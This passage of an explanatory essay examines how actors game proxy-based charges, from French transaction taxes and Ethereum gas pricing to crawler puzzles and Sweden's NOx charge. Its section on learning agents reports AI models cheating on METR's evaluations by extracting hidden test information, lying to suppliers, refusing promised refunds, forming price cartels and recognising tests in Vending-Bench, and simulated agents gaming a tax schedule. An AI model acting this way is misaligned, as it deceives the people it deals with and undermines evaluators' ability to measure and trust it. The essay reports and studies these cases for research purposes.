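A Tobin tax aims to discourage rapid trading, but the base of the French tax includes only each buyer's net purchases at the end of the day. A program that buys 10,000 shares in the morning and sells them in the afternoon owes nothing, even if it repeats the trade a hundred times. *La taxation des transactions financières* (Capelle-Blancard, 2024), a study funded by Action Santé Mondiale, estimates that the tax reaches only 15% of trades. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des finances* (Naegelen, 2023), a report to the National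 Assembly, puts the untaxed share at 80% to 90%. Neither the market regulator nor Euroclear, the private company that collects the tax, knows the exact volume of same-day trading. Parliament voted to tax same-day trades from January 2018 but repealed the measure before it took effect.

The gap can even reward speculation. In *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets*, Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022) point out that an investor who usually holds shares for several days can avoid the tax by selling them on the day of purchase. At the original rate, this saved €20 on a €10,000 purchase.

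The law also exempts new share issues, transfers within a corporate group, temporary transfers such as share lending, and market making. Market makers are firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell, so that other investors can trade without waiting for a partner. The tax also does not cover most derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

### The tax on cancelled orders

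High-frequency programs cancel or change the great majority of their orders. Traders often do this to keep their prices up to date, but they can also manipulate a share's price by placing fictitious orders and then withdrawing them. When France's second tax began, the Tax Policy Center described it as a limit on this practice and noted that it was better targeted than a general tax on trades.

A firm that cancels more than 80% of its orders in a trading day owes a tax of 0.01% of the value of the excess. The statute, reproduced in French Business Law's *Article 235 ter ZD bis of the French General Tax Code*, allows the government to choose any threshold of two-thirds or more, and the government chose 80% in Journal officiel's *Décret no 2012-957 du 6 août 2012* (2012). Some descriptions instead give the threshold as two-thirds, which is the lowest the statute allows.

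The tax office finds the percentage by dividing the number of shares in cancelled and changed orders by the number in new and changed orders. Suppose a firm places orders for 1 million shares at €10 each, changes none and cancels 900,000. Its percentage is 90%. The excess over 80% is 100,000 shares, worth €1 million, so the firm owes €100.

The tax applies only to firms that operate in France and trade on their own account, and only when an algorithm sets the details of the order. The delay between an order and the instruction to change or cancel it must also fall within the decree's limit of half a second. AMAFI explains that the tax office applies this limit to the median delay over the previous month. A trading desk with a median of 0.6 seconds would therefore seem to be outside the tax even if it cancelled 49% of its orders almost instantly.

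| | Share tax | Order tax |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Net purchases at the end of the day | Value of cancelled and changed orders above 80% |
| Rate | 0.2% at first, 0.4% since 2025 | 0.01% |
| Link to France | Headquarters of the company whose shares change hands | Place where the trading firm operates |
| Main gaps | Same-day trades, derivatives, market making | Orders just under either limit, market making, trading from abroad |
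| Revenue | €1.86 billion in 2024 | None, or under €100,000 |

### What an empty account can mean

Eichfelder and colleagues, citing two earlier studies, report that the order tax raised nothing. *Amendement no I-CF1316* (Labaronne, 2018), a rejected proposal to abolish the tax, cites a government inspection report that put the yield below €100,000. Either amount is negligible for a tax on one of the busiest activities in finance.

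This could be a sign of success. Revue Banque, a French banking magazine, described the tax as a deterrent and expected even a 0.01% rate to wipe out the profit on the trades it covered. If traders had responded by giving up fictitious orders, the tax would have achieved its purpose while raising nothing.

It could also mean that traders stayed just inside the limits. Naegelen gives an example from an academic study in which a trader orders 100,000 shares and, a tenth of a second later, cancels all but 25,000. The trader has cancelled 75% of the order and owes nothing. Labaronne adds that a firm can wait slightly more than half a second before cancelling. Neither gives figures for how many firms did this.

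The exemption for market making is a further explanation, because most high-frequency trading is market making. Eichfelder and colleagues cite research on the stock exchange group NYSE Euronext in which market makers submitted about 70% of new orders, including those they later cancelled. The exemption therefore covers much of the activity that the tax was meant to reach.

Finally, many high-frequency traders may already have been abroad, for example in London, leaving the tax little activity to move. The Tax Policy Center noted when the tax began that few of them operated in France, and Labaronne says that the great majority of high-frequency orders for French shares come from abroad. This would count against a claim, quoted by Naegelen, that the tax merely moved harmful trades to other countries.

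Revenue is the same in all of these cases, just as both fleets paid the archive nothing but did very different amounts of harm. A better test would compare orders and cancellations before and after the tax, including those sent from abroad. Eichfelder and colleagues report that the economists Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann, in a study published by the European Central Bank, found no effect on trading activity. That makes a large fall in harm less likely, though trading activity is only a proxy for manipulation.

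### How investors avoided the share tax

The share tax is much better documented. Coelho (2014), in *Dodging Robin Hood*, compared large French companies with large Dutch and Belgian ones before and after August 2012. To remove seasonal effects such as the summer lull, she subtracted the change over the same months of 2011. She did the same for Italy, which introduced a similar tax in March 2013, using Spanish companies as the comparison.

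In the first month, trading in French shares on the exchange fell by 24% relative to the comparison group. Close to 80% of the fall came from fewer trades, and the rest from smaller ones. Coelho then distinguished between several ways to avoid the tax.

In France, over-the-counter trading, which dealers arrange privately, fell by 45% in August and had recovered by September. Some investors had apparently bought early, in July, just as the archive's fleet could download everything the day before a charge began.

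In Italy, many investors moved their trades from over the counter to an exchange, where the tax was lower. The 2013 rate was 0.12% on an exchange and 0.22% over the counter. Over-the-counter trading in Italian shares fell by 85% compared with Spain and stayed low for months. Trading on the Italian exchange did not fall, which Coelho attributes to the trades that moved there. French investors paid the same rate in both places, so they had no such reason to move. The difference between the two countries seems to have lasted. Naegelen reports that in 2022 trading platforms handled 85% of Italian share trading by value and 56% of French. The shift may have been good for Italy, because regulators can observe trades on an exchange more easily than private ones.

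Other investors could switch to a contract for difference, in which the seller pays the buyer any rise in a share's price and the buyer pays the seller any fall. An investor who would have bought €10,000 of shares gets the same gain or loss without owning any, and so owes no share tax. The French law exempts purchases that market makers use to cover their own risk, so a bank that sells such a contract may be able to buy the matching shares tax-free. Coelho could not measure this switching directly, because dealers did not have to report these contracts. Italy began to tax derivatives in September 2013, but usually at much lower rates than shares.

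Few investors seem to have moved their trades abroad to avoid the French tax. Coelho looked at American depositary receipts, which represent foreign shares and trade in the United States. The tax did not cover them until December 2012, yet trading did not clearly shift to them. In Sweden, by contrast, trading in Stockholm fell by 60% under a 1% tax in 1986, and trading in the affected companies' shares moved to London.

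The base explains much of the contrast. Sweden taxed trades that went through Swedish intermediaries, so investors could avoid the tax by using British ones. France taxes purchases of French companies' shares wherever the buyer and broker are, and a company will not move its headquarters to spare its shareholders a 0.2% tax. The same law based the order tax on the trader's location, which is much easier to change.

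Coelho estimates that these responses together explain up to 60% of the reported gap between expected and actual revenue. According to AMAFI, France collected €199 million in 2012 against a forecast of €537 million, and €766 million in 2013 against an original forecast of €1.6 billion. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the forecasts overestimated how much trading the tax would cover.

### An elasticity of −135

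Coelho estimates the elasticity of trading, which is the percentage change in trading for each 1% rise in its cost, at −135 for high-frequency traders and −3.25 for the lasting response of ordinary investors. Most earlier estimates for taxes on shares lay between −0.5 and −1.7.

If trading costs average 3% of a share's value, a tax of 0.01% raises those costs by a third of a percent. With an elasticity of −135, high-frequency trading would then fall by 45%. Italy's tax on high-frequency orders was 0.02%, which implies a fall of 90%.

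Coelho had no separate data on high-frequency trading. She assumed that it made up 40% of exchange trading, that high-frequency traders paid only the order tax and everyone else only the share tax, and that each group was equally sensitive to costs in both countries. If *H* is the elasticity for high-frequency traders and *S* the one for everyone else, the fall in exchange trading in each country is a weighted sum of the two responses:

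France: 0.4 × (0.01/3) × *H* + 0.6 × (0.2/3) × *S* = −0.31

Italy: 0.4 × (0.02/3) × *H* + 0.6 × (0.1/3) × *S* = −0.425

The solution is *H* = −135 and *S* = −3.25. The French figure of 31% is the lasting fall for the most heavily traded fifth of shares, which Coelho considered the best match for the Italian market.

The Italian figure is less reliable. Exchange trading in Italy did not fall, but Coelho inferred a hidden fall of 42.5%. She reasoned that the lost over-the-counter business had moved to the exchange, which would have raised trading there by that much, so an equal amount of existing exchange trading must have disappeared. But some of that business may have stopped altogether. If half stopped and half moved, the same equations give an elasticity of about −29.

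The elasticity also depends on the assumed cost of trading. High-frequency firms pay much less than 3%, as Coelho acknowledges in calling her estimate an upper bound. If their costs are 80% lower, a tax of 0.01% raises those costs by 1.67%, and a 45% fall in trading gives an elasticity of −27.

It is also hard to see how the order tax could have cut high-frequency trading by almost half, since it exempted most of that trading and Colliard and Hoffmann could not connect it with any change in activity. High-frequency traders often trade with slower investors, so the share tax could have reduced their business indirectly. In Coelho's equations, that reduction would appear as a response to the order tax.

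These traders still plausibly respond more strongly than other people. They make a tiny profit on each of a huge number of trades, so a very small tax can turn a gain into a loss, and they can easily change their programs. The evidence for a large elasticity is stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

### Short-run and lasting effects

Later work suggests that much of the fall in trading was temporary. Colliard and Hoffmann found that the fall over two months was closer to 10% than to the first month's 24%. They found that trading fell by about 20% in less liquid shares, which are harder to buy and sell quickly, but found no significant lasting fall in the most liquid ones.

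Eichfelder and colleagues used large companies traded in London and Frankfurt for comparison and accounted for investors having known since March 2012 that the tax was coming. Trading in the affected shares rose shortly before the deadline, dropped sharply in August and then largely recovered. Comparing July with August counts the early purchases twice, once as extra trading before the tax and once as missing trading after it.

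They found a lasting fall of 10.2% to 13.7% in trading of the less liquid shares, though it was not statistically significant in their main analysis. These shares make up about a quarter of trading, so the average fall across all taxed shares was only 2.7% to 3.6%. Some trading also moved to untaxed shares that were cheap to trade. Eichfelder and colleagues criticize Coelho for looking at only three weeks on either side of the deadline. Her 2014 paper does separate temporary from lasting effects, but it treats the change from June to September as lasting, and that is a short period for judging a permanent tax.

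The lasting response to a charge matters more for its design than the response in the first month. An authority that looked only at August 2012 would have seen exchange trading fall by a quarter and might have concluded that the tax had greatly changed behaviour, when many investors had simply bought earlier, in July.

### Gas on Ethereum

On Ethereum, the harm is the work that one user's program creates for everyone else. Every computer in the network, called a node, runs each new transaction to check the result. If transactions require too much work, ordinary computers cannot keep up, and the network comes to depend on a few powerful ones.

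Ethereum charges for this work in units called gas. Each basic operation uses a fixed amount of gas, and the user pays for the total at a price per unit. Ethereum also limits the total gas in each block, the batch of transactions that nodes process together. Yang, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism*, explain that the Ethereum Foundation set these amounts by timing each operation on a single computer, so that one gas would represent about a microsecond of work. Gas is therefore a proxy for the load on thousands of different machines.

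In 2016 an attacker exploited an error in Ethereum's price list. The EXTCODESIZE operation, which looks up the size of another program's code, cost only 20 gas, although a node might have to read from its disk, which is far slower than arithmetic. The attacker could call it over 50,000 times in a single transaction for about a million gas. The network slowed badly, even though every transaction paid the correct fee and stayed within the limit.

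Ethereum's developers responded in October 2016 with Ethereum Improvement Proposal 150, which raised the price of EXTCODESIZE from 20 gas to 700 and increased the prices of several other operations that read from disk. At the new price, 50,000 calls cost 35 million gas, much more than a block could then hold.

Yang and colleagues tested the revised prices by running more than 2 million blocks of real transactions on a powerful server and an ordinary desktop. If the prices had been accurate, each operation would have taken about 1,000 nanoseconds per unit of gas. On the server, an operation that retrieves the identifying code of an earlier block took 34,343 nanoseconds per gas on average, but the median was 110. Most calls were fast because the data was already in memory, but at least a quarter took more than 87,000 nanoseconds per gas.

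No fixed price could be right for both kinds of call, just as no flat price per request suits both the archive's cached pages and its obscure ones. Yang and colleagues also found that the price list disadvantaged nodes on modest computers, since the same unit of gas could require more work from them.

### Attackers and cost-cutters

In *Broken Metre*, published in 2020, Daniel Perez and Benjamin Livshits used a genetic algorithm to search for programs that exploited the remaining errors. The algorithm started with many random programs, kept those that ran most slowly per unit of gas, combined and altered them, and repeated the process. It produced programs that ran roughly a hundred times more slowly than typical ones for the same amount of gas. Perez and Livshits concluded that nodes on ordinary hardware could not have kept up with the network during an attack using such programs.

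This is strong evidence that an automatic search can find large gaps in a detailed price list, but weaker evidence about an agent that only minimizes its bill. The attacker looks for the program that creates the most load per unit of gas, even if the program does nothing useful. A cost-cutting agent would never pay for 50,000 pointless lookups, because it looks for the least gas that will complete a task.

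An agent that minimizes its gas bill does harm only when the cheapest way to do a task also puts a heavy load on the network's nodes. Suppose a program can complete a task with 1,000 gas and 1,000 microseconds of work, or with 900 gas and 9,000 microseconds. The agent saves 10% by choosing the second method, and the load on every node rises ninefold. If the second method cost 1,100 gas, the agent would ignore it, but an attacker trying to slow the network would still prefer it. Perez and Livshits's result is therefore close to a worst case for the harm that a given amount of gas can cause, and ordinary use should normally do much less.

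The two are technically close, though, because someone could use the same genetic algorithm to cut costs by changing the score to the gas used per completed task. The search would then keep underpriced operations whenever they were useful.

Ethereum users have done ordinary cost-cutting of this kind, with no wish to slow the network down. To discourage clutter, Ethereum used to refund some gas to users who deleted stored data. Some users began to store worthless data when gas was cheap and delete it when gas was expensive, because the refund was then worth more. Suppose that storing an item costs 20 gas and deleting it brings a net refund of 10. If gas costs 1 cent a unit at night and 5 cents at midday, the user spends 20 cents and later saves 50. In the meantime, every node has to keep the item. The refund had made clutter profitable, and users sold the stored refunds to each other as "gas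 tokens". In August 2021 the developers reduced the refunds enough to end the practice.

### Separate prices for separate resources

Ethereum's developers have kept revising the price list. They raised the charge for reading stored data again in December 2019. In April 2021 they raised the charge for a transaction's first read of an item and cut it sharply for later reads of the same item. This matched the charge more closely to the work required, because the item is usually in memory after the first read.

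Ethereum still measured computation, permanent storage and the data that users send in a single unit, gas, even though these strain different parts of a computer. In March 2024 it introduced a separate market for blobs, which are large packets of temporary data that nodes delete after a few weeks. Blobs have their own gas and their own price, which rises when demand is high. Heavy demand for computation therefore no longer raises the price of this data, and posting it no longer uses up the gas available for computation.

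Pricing blobs separately from ordinary transactions created new gaps between the two prices. Users can still send data in ordinary transactions, so in May 2025 the developers raised the price of transactions that consist mostly of data. The price of blobs had at times fallen almost to zero, although nodes still had to check them. In December 2025 the developers tied the minimum blob price to the price of computation. They also capped a single transaction at about 16.8 million gas. For Glamsterdam, an upgrade planned for 2026, they proposed a broader repricing, including higher charges for adding permanent data.

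The archive could apply this lesson by setting separate prices for requests, records and data, which would make bundling less profitable. It would also have to keep the prices in proportion to each other, or the fleet would shift its work to whichever was too low. Ethereum can at least measure most of the load directly, by timing operations on real machines. It can also apply a new price to every user at once, because a node rejects any transaction that breaks the current rules. The archive cannot enforce a new price on the mirror in this way.

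### Prices and puzzles for web crawlers

In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters and relays traffic for many websites, began to test Pay Per Crawl, a service that lets site owners charge crawlers a set price per request. A crawler that requests a page either agrees to pay or gets a message that payment is required. The service can bill only crawlers that identify themselves, so a site still has to detect and block the others.

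Other sites charge in computing time instead of money. Anubis, a free program released by the developer Xe Iaso in January 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a small mathematical puzzle before the site loads. A person visiting the site barely notices the delay, but a company that sends millions of requests might have to do a lot of computing.

The cost may still be too low to matter to a company. Suppose each puzzle takes one second on a processor that rents for 4 cents an hour. The archive's fleet could solve 100,000 puzzles for about $1.11, compared with the $100 it would pay at a tenth of a cent per request. The fleet would probably pay even less, because solving one puzzle usually earns a browser a pass that lasts for some time, and a crawler that saves the pass can use it to read many pages. The puzzles are also harder on people with old phones than on companies with fast servers,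 just as Ethereum's gas prices disadvantaged less powerful machines.

Puzzles can also stop crawlers because many simple ones do not run the code on a page and so cannot solve even an easy puzzle. That protection lasts only until the crawlers' owners improve them. In August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts software projects, reported that AI crawlers could now solve Anubis's puzzles, after months in which the program had helped considerably.

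Most public evidence consists of reports like this one from operators of individual sites. These operators, like the archive with its meter, cannot tell whether a crawler that disappears has stopped crawling or moved elsewhere.

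## Experiments with learning agents

Unlike a website operator, researchers who build a simulated world can record everything an agent does in it, including actions that carry no charge. In such experiments, agents have avoided taxes, cheated on tests and deceived business partners. Most of the experiments did not charge agents for harm, so they give only indirect evidence about how agents would respond to such a charge.

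### A simulated economy with an income tax

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulated world in which four agents with different building skills gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. The agents start with no knowledge of the world and learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and come to favour those that raise a numerical reward. Their reward rises with the money they have and falls with the labour they do.

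Each run has ten tax periods. At the start of a period, a government sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end, it collects the tax and divides the money equally among the agents. In one version the government is also a learning program, and its reward is the economy's total income multiplied by a measure of equality.

The agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes. In an invented example, the tax rate is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 10% on anything above that. Two agents each earn 200 coins over two periods, and neither misreports its income. One earns 100 coins in each period and pays 40 twice, or 80 in all. The other earns all 200 in one period and pays 40 on the first 100 and 10 on the second 100, or 50 in all.

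If the rates instead rise with income, from 10% on the first 100 coins to 40% above that, the steady earner pays 20 coins and the alternating earner pays 50. Consistent with this, the revised paper, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), reports that the agents did not game a simplified version of the American federal income tax, which has rising rates.

The other agents bear the cost of this avoidance. When one agent pays 30 coins less, each of the four receives an equal share that is 7.5 coins smaller. The avoider gains 22.5 coins overall and the other three lose 7.5 each, although total production is unchanged.

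Avoidance was also unusually easy in this simulated world. The agents' reward depended on the money they had accumulated, so a period with no income reduced it little. A person who has to pay rent every month would find it harder to earn income only in alternate years.

The learning government's tax rates neither rose nor fell steadily with income. In the 2021 version, the highest rates applied to income between 39 and 160 coins, and the rates between 160 and 510 were among the lowest. An agent could therefore save tax by alternating between low and high incomes, as long as the high ones stayed in the low-tax range. Compared with the other tax systems, this schedule produced at least 64% more incomes between 204 and 510 coins and 92% fewer above 510. This resembles how Japanese carmakers bunched their models at convenient weights, although alternating may not explain the whole shift in incomes.

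Even with this gaming, the learned schedule outperformed the alternatives. In the 2020 experiments, it beat the next best system by 16% on the combined measure of equality and income. That system used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates according to how incomes are distributed and how strongly they respond to tax. In the 2021 experiments, the advantage was over 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten.

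Unlike a tax office, the learning government could practise on the agents over hundreds of millions of simulated steps, and it was rewarded for the final distribution of money rather than the taxes it collected. These advantages let it adjust its rates to whatever gaming appeared. The comparison does not show how much better it would have done if the agents had been unable to shift their income.

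A tax office would be more likely to estimate the response from its records. Zheng and colleagues tried this in the simulation. A standard regression gave an elasticity of income of about 0.87, but Saez's formula worked best when they assumed an elasticity of about 3. They attribute much of the mismatch to agents' effects on each other. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and the two least skilled agents earned less from selling these materials, even though their incomes never reached that bracket.

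The experiment shows that learning agents can discover avoidance without being taught, but because it used an income tax, it doesn't show how much harm a badly designed externality charge would cause. A similar schedule could harm the archive. Suppose the archive charges a tenth of a cent for each of the first 100,000 requests a day and a quarter of that for each additional request. The fleet would pay $200 for two ordinary days, but only $125 if it sent all 200,000 requests on one of them. With other readers using 70% of the server's capacity, the fleet's doubled traffic would raise the load from 90% to 110%, and the site would fail every other day.

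Later researchers have replaced trained agents with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten, Li and colleagues had one model propose tax schedules while up to 100 others, each playing a worker with a different background, decided how much to work. This design suits the study of work effort better than avoidance, because the workers cannot stockpile goods or postpone house purchases.

### Cheating on a test of ability

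A test score is also a proxy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and estimates their 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is how long a human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software.

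METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

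| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. To see why they differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts can mislead if the model cheats mainly on tasks that it can't solve. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

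Many of these actions were closer to evasion than to avoidance, because they broke the rules of the task. METR could mark them as failures, but only when it detected them. A company that charges agents for their measured harm would have the same problem if an agent could access the meter. An agent that can read a hidden grading program might also be able to find out how a server counts requests, or change the count.

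The results don't show how strongly a model responds to a price, because METR didn't vary the cost of cheating. METR also believes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A useful follow-up would give the same model the same tasks with different penalties and check its work for cheating that the grader missed. If a larger penalty reduced only the cheating that the grader caught, the model would have learned to avoid detection.

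### Businesses that maximize their bank balance

Some simulations more closely resemble a company that sends out agents. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. They had to order stock, set prices and pay daily fees, and every model had some runs in which it lost track of its orders or got stuck in pointless loops. Newer models do much better, so the research company Andon Labs now uses a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs the business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance.

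That score leaves out what customers and suppliers lose. A model that refuses a $2.50 refund ends the day with $2.50 more than if it had paid. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than its rivals while avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. It promised one customer a refund and then decided not to pay.

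Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives detailed examples from September. Each model started with $500 and ran the business alone six times. The three also competed against each other in four games. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had invented the number on purpose.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The competitor matched the $1.00 price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices.

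| Model | Average final balance when alone | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
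| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

The most profitable model never lied. An agent with enough skill at ordering and pricing can apparently do well without deceiving anyone, though this model might have earned even more by lying. Among the other models, profit and misconduct were not clearly related. With five models and a handful of runs each, differences in general ability could easily hide a relation.

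A comparison between two Claude models has the same difficulty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and made less money. Of the kinds of misconduct seen in earlier models, it engaged only in price-fixing, and did so less often. But it also did worse on an unrelated test. At its highest effort setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Its lower profit may therefore have had little to do with its better conduct.

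Andon Labs thought Opus 4.8 held back more from fear of the consequences than for ethical reasons. If so, a charge might influence such an agent, provided it expected to have to pay. The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, a later model, lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

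These simulations show what capable models may do when a score leaves out harm to others, but not how the same models would behave if they were charged for that harm. Suppose the score fell by $3 for every complaint still open at the end of a week. Paying a $2.50 refund would then cost less than ignoring the customer, but marking the complaint as resolved without paying would cost nothing. An experiment would therefore have to count customers who got their money back as well as open complaints.

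The instructions may also have encouraged misconduct. One version told the models to do whatever it takes to maximize their bank balance. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work for Anthropic, the instructions for the competitive games threatened to shut down agents that made less profit. A person given such orders in a game might bluff without being dishonest in ordinary life. But a company that deploys agents to make money may give them similar instructions.

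Some models can also tell that the business isn't real. In November, the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was taking a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, including that each product had a reference price and a price elasticity. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly, and finished twelfth. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because no real customer loses money, so its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real shop.

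### Training under a price on length

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and every token takes computing power. Developers who want shorter working can subtract from the reward for each extra token during training. This penalty acts as a charge on a proxy for computing power, although the developer sets it within training and no one pays money.

A simple penalty on tokens can teach a model to guess instead of working out the answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the model loses 0.1 points for every 100 tokens. If 1,500 tokens of working give it a 90% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.9 − 1.5, or −0.6. An immediate 10-token guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score of 0.05 − 0.01, or 0.04.

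*Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a length penalty designed to avoid this. Moonshot AI compared several answers to the same problem. A correct answer received a bonus of 0.5 if it was the shortest, a penalty of 0.5 if it was the longest, and a proportional amount in between. A wrong answer could receive the penalty but never the bonus, so a short wrong guess earned nothing for being short. The developers found that the penalty could slow learning at first, so they introduced it only after an initial period of training.

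In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) gave no reward for a wrong answer and slightly less than 1 for a correct answer that was long compared with other correct answers to the same question. On mathematics problems, this cut the amount of reasoning substantially with only a small loss of accuracy. The models had evidently been writing a good deal that they did not need, much as a fleet of agents may request the same page several times.

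The researchers in these studies put a price on tokens and measured accuracy separately. They found that a carefully designed price reduced accuracy only a little, which is one encouraging result for charges. Tokens are also a fairly good proxy for the amount of computing when one model works alone on a problem.

Token count would be a worse proxy for electricity use if the agent could use tools. Suppose an agent can solve a scheduling problem with 2,000 tokens of careful reasoning, or with 200 tokens that start a program that tests every possible schedule. If the program runs for an hour on a hundred processors, the second method cuts the token charge by 90% but probably uses far more electricity. If the charge covered only the agent's own tokens, it could also ask a helper to do the reasoning. Studies that use mathematics problems with known answers give little information about either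 way of reducing the charge.

People read a model's reasoning to check for misconduct, so shortening it may also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train against this reasoning, since doing so could pressure a model to conceal its intentions. A length penalty does not target any particular content, but a model that writes less may leave out steps a monitor would want to see.

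### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments both charged agents based on a proxy for harm and measured the harm itself. The tax in *The AI Economist* was not a charge for harm, Andon Labs observed harm without charging for it, and the studies of length penalized length but gave the models little opportunity to move their work elsewhere.

A direct test could copy the archive example. Experimenters would set up an archive and a mirror, ask fleets of agents to collect the same records, and randomly assign each fleet to pay nothing, pay per request, or pay for the server time it used. In all three conditions, they would record the load on both servers and the delays for other readers.

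Suppose that a fleet sends 100,000 requests a day to the archive when there is no charge, and that under a charge per request it sends 40,000 to the archive and 30,000 to the mirror. The archive's meter would show a fall of 60%, but half of the missing requests would have moved to the mirror, a diversion ratio of 0.5. If a request did one and a half times as much harm at the mirror as at the archive, total harm would fall by only 15%. The agents might also bundle their requests, so server time would be a better measure than the number of requests.

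Repeating the test with weaker and stronger models could show whether agents improve faster at avoiding a charge or at doing less of the harmful activity. Experimenters could also vary the instructions, asking some fleets only to collect the records and others to keep the bill as low as possible. To make models less likely to recognize the test, experimenters could hide it in ordinary work and change the details between runs.

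## Charges designed to be harder to game

The archive charges for requests because requests are easy to count. If it could charge for the slowdown itself, the fleet would gain much less from bundling. Sweden has had a charge of this kind on air pollution since 1992. Economists and computer scientists have proposed other designs for cases where nobody can measure each actor's harm, or where the payer supplies the measurements. Each design still leaves an optimizing agent other ways to try to game the charge.

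### Measuring the harm itself

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that form when fuel burns, and they contribute to respiratory disease and acidification. Two boilers that burn the same fuel can emit very different amounts, depending on temperature and air supply, so fuel use would be a poor proxy for emissions. Sweden instead charges large combustion plants for each kilogram they emit, measured by continuous monitoring. The International Energy Agency's *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge* reports that the government raised the rate from its original 40 kronor (SEK) to SEK 50 in 2008.

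The state returns almost all the money to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce. Suppose a plant produces 100 gigawatt-hours and emits 300 kilograms of NOx per gigawatt-hour, while the average plant emits 200. At SEK 40 per kilogram, it pays SEK 1.2 million and gets SEK 800,000 back. A plant that emits less than the average per gigawatt-hour gets back more than it pays. *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) explains that the refund made a high rate politically possible and protected large plants from smaller competitors that did not pay the charge.

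The refund hardly weakens the incentive to cut emissions. A plant that emits one kilogram less saves SEK 40 but also shrinks the refund pool by SEK 40, so it loses its share of that money. No owner has ever produced more than 12% of the energy, so even the largest kept at least SEK 35.20 of the saving. In *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006) conclude that the incentive is essentially the same as under a tax if there are many producers. But if all the plants acted as one, they would get back whatever they paid, and the charge would give them no reason to cut emissions.

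Average emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years and by 50% between 1992 and 2007. Total emissions stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year, even though by 2007 the charge covered about 400 plants instead of 200 and energy output had risen by 77%. Most plants emitted well below the limits that already applied to them individually, which suggests that the charge had an effect of its own. Researchers found no measurable effect in France, which charged about 1% of the Swedish rate and did not require continuous monitoring.

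The Swedish plants still moved some of the harm outside the base. Measures that reduce NOx often increase carbon monoxide, nitrous oxide and ammonia, which the charge does not cover. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner roughly estimate that these increases made up 23% of the total cost of the policy, or about SEK 6 to 9 for each kilogram of NOx avoided. If a kilogram of NOx does SEK 40 of harm, the best charge under the formula *h* − *gL* is about SEK 31 to 34.

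An optimizing agent might go further in that direction, but it might also find cheap ways to reduce NOx that people missed. About a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing, because operators achieved them by fine-tuning combustion. In 1996 pulp and paper plants were still emitting 336 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, although cutting to 250 would have been the cheapest response to the charge.

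The refund also gives an agent a second number to manipulate. Suppose the archive charges for server time and returns the money in proportion to the number of records each company collects. Two companies each pay $50, collect 10,000 records and get $50 back. One of them then requests 20,000 cached records it does not need, which adds $1 to its charges. It now has three-quarters of the records and gets back $75.75 of the $101 pool, for a profit of $24.75. A Swedish plant cannot do this as easily, because it has to burn fuel to produce more energy.

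### Charging everyone for the total

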